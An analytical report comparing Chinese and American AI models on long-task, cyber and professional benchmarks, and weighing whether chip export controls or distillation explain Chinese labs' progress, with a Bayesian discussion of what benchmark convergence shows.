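A small gap in per-step accuracy can become a large gap on long tasks, even if the weaker model isn't especially bad at planning. Suppose a job has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. The model then finishes the job with probability p^n. Models that get 99% and 98% of steps right will finish a 10-step job 90% and 82% of the time, but a 100-step job only 37% and 13% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so their success rates fall more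 slowly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. It then runs each model on every task several times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

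p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

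### DeepSeek's results in 2025

In June 2025, METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, after running each one eight times on 131 tasks. The table shows three of them and OpenAI's o3. Each lag is counted from the release dates of the older American models whose METR time horizons are just above and just below the Chinese model's.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon | Lag |
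|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 9–35 | 3.9 minutes | 3.4–6.2 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 14–51 | 4.3 minutes | 3.0–4.3 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 13–64 | 3.8 minutes | 5.7–7.2 months |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 46–169 | 20.4 minutes | – |

R1's lag is close to the 4.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so R1 did not appear unusually weak at longer work on METR's tasks. R1-0528 was further behind, though the estimate is very rough. It would have been 11 to 12 months behind at the bottom of its confidence interval and only one to three months behind at the top.

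R1-0528's larger weakness was reliability. The 80% horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. On that measure, o3's horizon was more than five times as long as R1-0528's, compared with three times at 50%. R1-0528's lag grew to between 8.5 and 11.2 months, and it did slightly worse than the original R1.

The two horizons also determine the whole fitted curve for each model, so one can work out the success rates it predicts at other lengths:

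| Human time for the task | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 79% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 51% |
| 2 hours | 44% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 18% | 14% |

If the curves are right, R1-0528 trailed o3 most on short and medium tasks and was nearly level with it on eight-hour ones. The simple p^n calculation predicts the opposite. But the curves are least reliable for long tasks. In a March note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) warned that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures there flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. R1-0528's good predicted results on long tasks could therefore partly result from its failures on short ones.

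METR may also have underrated the Chinese models, because it spent roughly one workday per model finding suitable instructions and agent software, less than it had spent on some earlier models. The token budget was probably not a problem, because METR's preliminary analysis suggested that more tokens would not have helped the DeepSeek models much.

### Too few long tasks and too few Chinese models

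METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its list of long-task results in November 2025. By early May 2026 it had added eight more American models but no other Chinese ones. Open models take extra work because METR has to find a suitable host for them, and it doesn't promise to cover every notable release. METR's measurement of long tasks, the best known, therefore did not include DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it can't show what changed between K2 Thinking and the Chinese models of summer 2026.

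The leading models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, and none lasts over 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, equivalent to about four months of progress each way at the frontier's recent pace.

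The topics of the few tasks also matter. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the two-to-four-hour range once had only six tasks, mostly from computer security contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. A model that is weak at security could also get a short horizon even if it has no general trouble with long tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that equal ratios of human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. If the same was true of METR's older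 tasks, the threefold gap between R1-0528 and o3 reflected a substantial difference in ability, because nearly all of it lay above 30 minutes. V3 and R1 had horizons between two and 30 minutes, where a small change in ability moves the horizon a lot.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too long or too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by that factor, so the ratio between an American model's horizon and a Chinese model's stays the same.

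Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks far longer than the old ones and some that depend on judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who ran the new tests, say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

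### Short and long security tests

In a more recent comparison, the UK AI Security Institute gave the same models both short and long security tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The short test had 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. The long test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and each model had ten attempts at it.

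| Model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the 32-step exercise |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months |

The last figure is a minimum, because V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in security even when it was new. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models, so both of GLM-5.2's lags compare well with those.

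Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, connects the larger gap on the long exercise to the idea that open models can look strong but generalize less well than the best closed models. He may be right, but AISI calls the result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such exercises. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going, and only the second would be a problem with long tasks as such. AISI also thinks its setup probably underrated the open models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of them.

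In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI that month, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. The agencies also used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known software flaws. K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the test's most serious level, which the American models reached in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Both agencies call these results preliminary. As in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran without their usual safeguards.

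These gaps are large, but they don't necessarily mean K3 is much further behind in security than in general. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, so K3 was fairly close to the American models it matched on the Artificial Analysis index and far behind only the strongest ones. AISI also saw some of its largest jumps ever in security skills in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 came out three months later, so with the usual lag of five or six months, it would not yet have caught up with those jumps.

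The Decoder suggests another explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, as US officials allege, K3 would have learned little about offensive security, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of that kind. K3 could then do well at coding and office work but badly at offensive security, however many chips Moonshot had. This is plausible for K3, but it can't explain all Chinese models' results, because CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and only four months behind in security.

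A developer can also choose to leave a skill out. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33% three months earlier, so the deliberate reduction was small compared with the improvement. Such rapid improvement makes it unlikely that K3's weakness came from a lasting shortage of chips or data.

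### Long tasks on which Chinese models did well

GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running coding by agents, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* gives its score as 34.3%, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also narrowly led GPT-5.5 on FrontierSWE, another long coding test, by 74.4% to 72.6%. But GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 36 points on PortBench, which is also a long coding test.

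Kimi K3 led narrowly in web development. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives it a WebDev Arena rating of 1,678, compared with 1,634 for Claude Fable 5. These ratings come from votes on single pages, which are poor evidence about long tasks.

K3's other coding results are more relevant. K3 and Fable 5 were both at the frontier on KernelBench, which tests how well a model can speed up the small programs that run on GPUs. scaling01 points out that AI researchers need such programs for their experiments, so the skill saves them time and money. Moonshot also reported results on ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, which scaling01 considers unusually informative because of their scope and length. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, K3 spent 48 hours designing a small chip without help. A single success shows that K3 can sometimes keep going for two days, but not how often it fails.

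AA-Briefcase is the best counterexample, because its tasks are both long and private. K3 met 51% of the graders' requirements, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its analysis was about as good as Fable 5's, but its presentation was weaker. Artificial Analysis found that K3 averaged 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also only moderately behind Fable 5 on GDPval-AA's professional tasks.

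### Tax, healthcare and finance

The largest gaps on professional work appear in DAYJOB, a set of three tests from Surge AI. In the tax test, an agent gets 50 assignments and 1,789 files, and has to find problems that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it meets a threshold of 95% on the grading list. These scores are from November 2026, from Surge AI's *Benchmarks*:

| Test | Best American model | Claude Fable 5 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | Best Chinese model tested |
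|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 10.8% | – | 0% | Tencent's Hy4 Preview: 1.6% |
| Healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5: 48.3% | 11.2% | 4.0% | Hy4 Preview: 6.4% |
| Finance | Claude Opus 5.5: 42.5% | 18.3% | 5.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 17.0% |

K3.1 Pro was tested only on finance, so the tax and healthcare rows may exaggerate the current gap. The tax scores are also based on very few successes. The scores come in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests 250 attempts per model, so Hy4 Preview probably passed four times and the best model 27 times.

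A strict pass mark acts much like a long chain of steps. If an assignment has 20 requirements and a model has to meet 19 of them, a model that meets each one 90% of the time will pass 39% of assignments, while one that meets each 80% of the time will pass only 7%. K3 nearly matched Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, where partly correct work earns credit, but scored less than a third of Fable 5's result in finance. Some of the difference between those two gaps could come from the grading.

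The US–China gap in finance scores looks smaller in months than in points. K3.1 Pro came close to Fable 5's score four and a half months after Fable 5's release, which is an ordinary lag on the general indexes, although an American model not on Surge AI's list might have reached 17% earlier. The gap in points is huge because American scores more than doubled between June and October.

American companies' models differ as much from each other as they do from Chinese ones. In healthcare, K3 scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (4.4%), which came out a week earlier and ranked higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia, scored 0% in finance.

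### Length, secrecy or unfamiliar work?

Task length probably widens existing gaps between US and Chinese models rather than creating them, since errors accumulate over a long task. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on the short puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, while K3 came second on the long simulated projects of AA-Briefcase. If length were the main cause, Chinese models would do well on short tests and badly on long ones. AISI's two tests do show a longer lag on the longer exercise, but that result is based on few exercises.

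Secrecy does no better. AA-Briefcase is private and K3 did well on it. ExploitBench is public and K3 did badly.

The explanation that Chinese models are weaker on unfamiliar work fits more of the results. They have done best on web pages, ordinary programming and office documents, which are skills every developer wants to sell and for which stronger models provide plenty of training examples. They have done worst on abstract puzzles, research mathematics, software exploits and jobs in which the agent has to work out the real problem. Unfamiliarity would also explain why progress is rapid once a developer starts working on an area, as with K3.1 Pro in security.

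The unfamiliarity explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to call a task unfamiliar after seeing a model fail at it. In a fair test, independent experts would rate how much each benchmark resembles common training tasks before anyone looks at the scores. Researchers would then check whether those ratings predict the gaps better than task length does. Until someone does this, unfamiliarity is the best of the three explanations, but it is not well tested.

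### Do long tasks need more compute?

Training on long tasks almost certainly takes more compute than training on short ones. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a long task produces many more tokens, and the model fails more often. The average number of tokens needed per success is the length of an attempt divided by the chance of success.

Suppose a model solves a short problem half the time and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt. Each success takes 10,000 tokens on average. K3 wrote about 120,000 tokens per task on AA-Briefcase. If a model succeeded at tasks of that size only 5% of the time, each success would take 2.4 million tokens, 240 times as many. Partial credit reduces the number of tokens needed, because the model can then learn from unfinished work. Copying a stronger model's successful attempts reduces it much further, because someone else has already run the failed ones.

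This gives the fast-follower reading a sound mechanism, but the scores don't show that this mechanism is holding Chinese labs back. Moonshot's K3 did far better on AA-Briefcase than its K2.6, released only three months earlier. K3 is a very large model, so the improvement may well have taken a lot of compute, but Moonshot evidently obtained that compute.

Running long tasks also takes a lot of compute, but a lab's shortage of compute barely affects its test scores, because the tester usually pays for the run and gives every model the same budget. One attempt at AISI's 32-step exercise, capped at 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At these prices, any lab can afford enough attempts for a benchmark.

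A chip shortage would matter when many customers want long tasks done at once. K3 took an average of 56 minutes and cost $10.57 per AA-Briefcase task, and Artificial Analysis attributes the long time partly to the slow speed of Moonshot's own service. At that speed, a million such tasks a day would mean about 39,000 running at any moment, compared with roughly 16,000 for the faster Fable 5. These figures don't equal the number of chips needed, because one group of chips can handle several tasks together, but a company's chips do limit how many tasks it can run at once. scaling01 similarly argues that in a race or a war between the two countries, the number of copies of its models each side could run would matter as well as their quality. Heim's argument that chips mainly limit how widely a country can use AI therefore applies especially to long tasks.

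## Chips, distillation and efficiency behind the scores

To make Kimi K3 good at long tasks, Moonshot needed a lot of compute or a way to get by with less. It could have used restricted chips, rented chips legally, trained K3 more efficiently or trained it on a stronger model's answers, and K3's scores would look the same in each case. Public information about K3's origins comes mostly from accusations by US officials and by Anthropic, a competitor, and from press reports that rely on unnamed people, and very little of it is backed by documents.

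### The chips behind Kimi K3

The main accusation came on July 22, 2026, when Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell series, which includes the GB300, to Chinese companies. Kratsios published no evidence, as Stan noted at the time, and neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. His wording was more careful than many headlines. He stated as fact that Moonshot had the chips but called their use in training only likely, and he did not tie them to K3 in particular.

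*Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the US government was investigating the matter. A week later, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that, according to the government, Moonshot had used both purchased Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. If that is right, Moonshot got around Chinese import restrictions as well as American export rules.

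*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes financing papers that emerged in November and were seen by Bloomberg. According to these papers, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, also from the Blackwell series, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, using a 200 million yuan ($30 million) loan secured on the servers and on its contract with Moonshot. The papers don't show where the drinks company got the servers.

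Moonshot disputes the papers, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they did not deal with the firms involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export license.

Even if the papers are genuine, they can't show how Moonshot trained K3, because Moonshot signed the deal a month after K3's release. The deal is also small, covering 256 chips if each server has the usual eight.

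The rental was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350% above the American rate, so Moonshot would have paid about four and a half times what an American customer pays. The deal may be unusual, since AI Futures Project estimated that US sanctions make compute only about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. But it suggests that the controls can make chips very costly for a Chinese lab even when they fail to keep the chips out.

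The Information reported in July that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4, which would be much larger than K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). The report relies on unnamed sources and describes a plan, so it is weaker evidence than the financing papers.

If Moonshot did train K3 on restricted chips, enforcement is imperfect. But Moonshot would have broken the rules of one government, and perhaps two, to get the chips, which suggests that compute matters.

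The chips in Thailand may be a different case. Kratsios said Moonshot had violated export rules, but BIS did not issue its rule on foreign data centers until November, and Morrison Foerster considers the agency's claims about earlier rentals contestable. If renting was legal in spring 2026, K3 shows that the rules had a large gap, and critics can fairly say that the controls failed as then written. Supporters can answer that a model trained on rented Blackwell chips does not show what a Chinese lab can do without them.

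### How many chips does such a model need?

K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks, only a few of which process each token. It uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (3.7%) at a time, according to the configuration Moonshot published, as reported in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). DeepSeek R1 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%), according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

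A common rule of thumb puts the compute for pre-training at six operations per active parameter per token:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The table applies this to three open-weight models. DeepSeek and Meta published how much data they used. The 20 trillion tokens for K3 are an assumption based on a figure a Moonshot executive used as an example.

| Model | Country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
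|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (basis of R1) | China | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 104 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | US | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

On these figures, K3 took nearly four times as much pre-training compute as DeepSeek V3, but only a third as much as Llama 3.1-405B, a far weaker model that Meta released two years before K3. Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better comparison, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the size of their leading models or how much data they were trained on. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but those totals are for whole companies, and the cost of any one model can't be worked out from them.

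A chip at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP performs about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, the estimate for K3 works out to about 275,000 chip-days, or 2,750 chips running for 100 days. BIS approved exports of 150,000 chips for Tencent alone in the six months to May 2026, so a run of this size does not require large-scale smuggling. The 256 chips in Qingyang would need about a year and a half for the same run, even if each were twice as fast as a chip at the ceiling.

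This supports Amodei and Heim's argument that one strong model takes relatively few chips. But it leaves out reinforcement learning and all the experiments before the final run, which together could easily have taken more compute than the run itself.

The new rule on foreign data centers could still matter at this scale, since its threshold is about 570 chips of this type. Pre-training K3 on that many chips would take about 16 months, too slow for a lab to keep up with the frontier, so it would need licensed, Chinese or smuggled chips.

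### What Moonshot says about its efficiency

Moonshot attributes K3's performance to better methods. National Business Daily's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, described several of them on July 21. According to Moonshot, changes to the model's structure made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Moonshot also says that a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training, lets the model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion.

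Moonshot also changed attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In standard attention, computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much. Huang said that with Moonshot's version, training on text ten times as long takes only ten times as much computation. He also said that a new way of passing information between the model's layers made K3 25% more efficient to run.

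Moonshot released the weights in late July, so anyone can check how many experts K3 has and how its layers connect. The efficiency figures are much harder to check, because verifying the factor of 2.5 would require training models of the old and new designs with equal compute and comparing them, ideally at several sizes.

Even if accurate, the 2.5-fold gain is not extraordinary. Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given level of quality about fourfold a year. K3 came out a year after K2, so a 2.5-fold gain would be slower than that trend. If the optimizer's twofold saving came on top of it, the total would be fivefold, slightly faster than the trend. Neither figure suggests that Moonshot had made compute unimportant.

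K3 wasn't especially cheap to use, either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts it with R1, which sold at a deep discount. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis estimated that K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3's price includes the margin Moonshot chose, so it is only a rough guide to the compute K3 needs.

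Moonshot was also short of chips for its customers. Within 48 hours of the launch, demand was close to the limit of its cluster, and on July 19 it stopped accepting new subscriptions. Huang said the company had planned for a surge but had badly underestimated it. American companies can misjudge demand too, but a company that can easily buy or rent more chips does not usually have to turn away new customers. This is some of the best evidence for Heim's view that the controls limit how widely China can use its models more than they limit the quality of its best model.

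Efficiency gains best support the view that Chinese labs can do without the best chips. The usual reply is that American labs can use the same methods with more chips. That reply is particularly strong in Moonshot's case because Moonshot publishes its research. But American labs would need time to adopt these methods, and they may already have similar unpublished ones.

### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable 5?

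Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He said the company ran a "sophisticated internal platform" to do this and switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation.

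Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, too late for Fable to have influenced K3's basic design. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traces K3's architecture and training techniques to a talk that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, gave in March. Moonshot may still have had time to use Fable's answers in the last stage of training, and it could have used older Claude models for much longer.

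Moonshot had already responded to similar rumors the day before Kratsios's post. Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. That denial does not rule out all distillation, since a lab can design and pre-train its own model and still use Claude's answers to teach it particular skills. China's government rejected the accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September its Commerce Ministry said such charges had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports.

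*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside researchers also objected to the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations. National Business Daily adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a Moonshot competitor, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance, though he was otherwise very critical of the model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It later separately accused Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic published a much higher count for Alibaba, covering a period that partly overlaps with that of the first Alibaba count.

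| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before late February 2026 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Before late February 2026 | Agent work, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before late February 2026 | Agent coding, use of tools |
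| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | – |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Improving its Qwen models |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. It identified Moonshot by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

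Outsiders can't check these attributions, and Anthropic competes with the labs and supports chip controls. But an ordinary customer has little obvious reason to send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations in February.

In its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' conversations to Claude and using its replies as training data. The report also mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, though its introduction does not name the lab. This makes Kratsios's claim about Fable more plausible but does not confirm it.

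### How much does distillation help?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab gained from them. DeepSeek had the fewest by far, yet CAISI judged its V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested that spring. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, but its models are not generally seen as the main challenge to the leading American ones. But Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected, and the labs could also have collected answers from other American models.

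Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, because it involves far less text. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion assumed for K3's pre-training.

The collected exchanges could still be valuable for teaching a model to work as an agent. Fable 5 takes about 67 turns to finish a task on AA-Briefcase. If each exchange was one turn, Moonshot would have collected about 50,000 completed tasks of that length. Generating that many successful examples with its own weaker model would take a great deal of compute. K3 was strongest at coding and office work, which Anthropic says Moonshot targeted among other areas, but these also bring in the most customers.

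Published estimates of how much distillation has narrowed the gap are little more than informed guesses. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated that it had cut the American lead roughly in half, but he did not explain how Anthropic had arrived at this. Seth reports that he also said virtually all the leading Chinese labs were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was shutting down accounts that helped them do so, "on the order of millions of accounts per week". Epoch AI guesses that the effect is larger, with training on other models' outputs narrowing the gap several-fold, but it considers its evidence weak.

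Distillation's effect could be measured properly by training two copies of the same pre-trained model with equal compute, one with Claude's answers and one without, and comparing their scores, especially on held-out tests. Moonshot could do this easily, but has no reason to publish the result.

If distillation explains much of K3's score, the fast-follower reading is largely right about how Chinese models caught up, and chip controls can't protect the American lead on their own, since a lab can copy some of what American labs produced with their chips. People who think the controls are failing can make that point without claiming that Chinese labs no longer depend on American technology.

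Anthropic, by contrast, argues that distillation makes chip controls look ineffective when they are not, and that large-scale copying requires advanced chips. The first claim is reasonable, but the second depends on how a lab uses Claude's answers. Anthropic's computers produce those answers, and training K3 directly on 17 billion tokens would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for its pre-training. If a lab instead uses Claude to grade its own model's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, it needs chips to generate all those attempts, so chip controls would limit this kind of distillation much more than training directly on Claude's answers.

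### Reported delays in November 2026

The first reports of possible delays appeared around the time of the rule on foreign data centers. The Business Times, citing unnamed people, reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. Reports that month also described Z.ai as behind schedule.

If Moonshot's forecast is right, the setback for China would show more clearly in the lag than in any one model's scores. If the interval between new models grew from six months to twelve, the longest lag would grow by six months and the average by three, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Other Chinese labs could fill some of the gap, but those that also rent chips abroad would face the same problem.

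The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Existing data centers have until mid-February to get licenses, and Moonshot could turn to approved exports, Chinese chips or smuggled ones. The unnamed people may also have had reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage, because Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong.

Z.ai's delay is harder to interpret. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it can hardly explain why the company was already late that month. According to Stan, Z.ai also runs a data center that uses only Chinese chips, so it should depend less on foreign ones. If the Chinese chips are slowing its work, the older controls are partly responsible. But AI projects run late for many reasons, and American labs, which have far more chips, also postponed models in 2026.

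## Why matching scores cannot decide between the readings

Close benchmark scores count against the chip controls only if such scores would be less likely with working controls than with failing ones. Some supporters of the controls expected close scores, so the scores give them little reason to change their minds. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, for example, Heim advised Washington in spring 2025 not to pin its hopes on preventing "temporary model parity".

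### Four hypotheses and their predictions

Each reading covers two hypotheses. If the controls are failing, either Chinese labs get enough chips despite the rules, or chips matter little because good methods make up for weaker hardware. If Chinese labs are fast followers, either scarce compute causes their lag, or any follower would lag with or without controls.

| Hypothesis | Public tests | Held-out tests | Long tasks |
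|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leak | Close scores | Small gap, unless the labs trail for other reasons | Small gap while the supply of chips lasts |
| Chips matter little | Close scores | Small gap | Small gap, even as American labs add chips |
| Scarce compute causes the lag | Close scores after some months | Clear gap | Clear gap that grows as American labs add chips |
| Any follower would lag | Close scores after some months | Clear gap on new kinds of tasks | Clear gap at first, which closes within months |

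All four hypotheses predict close scores on public tests. Held-out tests separate the two readings better, though a lab with plenty of smuggled chips could still do badly on them if it had trained too narrowly for the public ones. Distinguishing scarce compute from an ordinary follower's lag is harder still, because it requires tracking how the gap changes as American labs add chips, which a single set of scores can't show. More than one hypothesis can also be true at once, since some chips can be smuggled while compute stays scarce.

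Scores also can't show whether the gap narrowed because chips leaked past export controls or because chips matter little. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reports no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. The researchers calculated that DeepSeek's training methods could reach the reported efficiency on the 2,048 H800 chips the company said it used. But they couldn't confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips, because it is hard to infer a model's hardware from its results.

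### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the controls are failing) / (probability if China is a fast follower)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone starts with even odds between the two readings. They think convergence on public tests is 90% likely if the controls are failing and 80% likely if China is a fast follower. Convergence then multiplies the odds that the controls are failing by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A clear gap on held-out tests might be 50% likely if the controls are failing and 80% likely if China is a fast follower, so finding one would multiply those odds by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

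| Evidence so far | If the controls are failing | If China is a fast follower | Belief that the controls are failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Convergence on public tests | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Gap on held-out tests as well | 50% | 80% | 41% |

Convergence hardly matters here, because both readings predict it. The held-out gap matters more but still leaves the question open.

Updating again for every new leaderboard would be a mistake, because leaderboards that rank the same models on similar tasks are not independent. Ten independent results as strong as the first would raise the belief from 50% to 76%, but ten such leaderboards provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one result than of ten.

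### What a held-out gap leaves open

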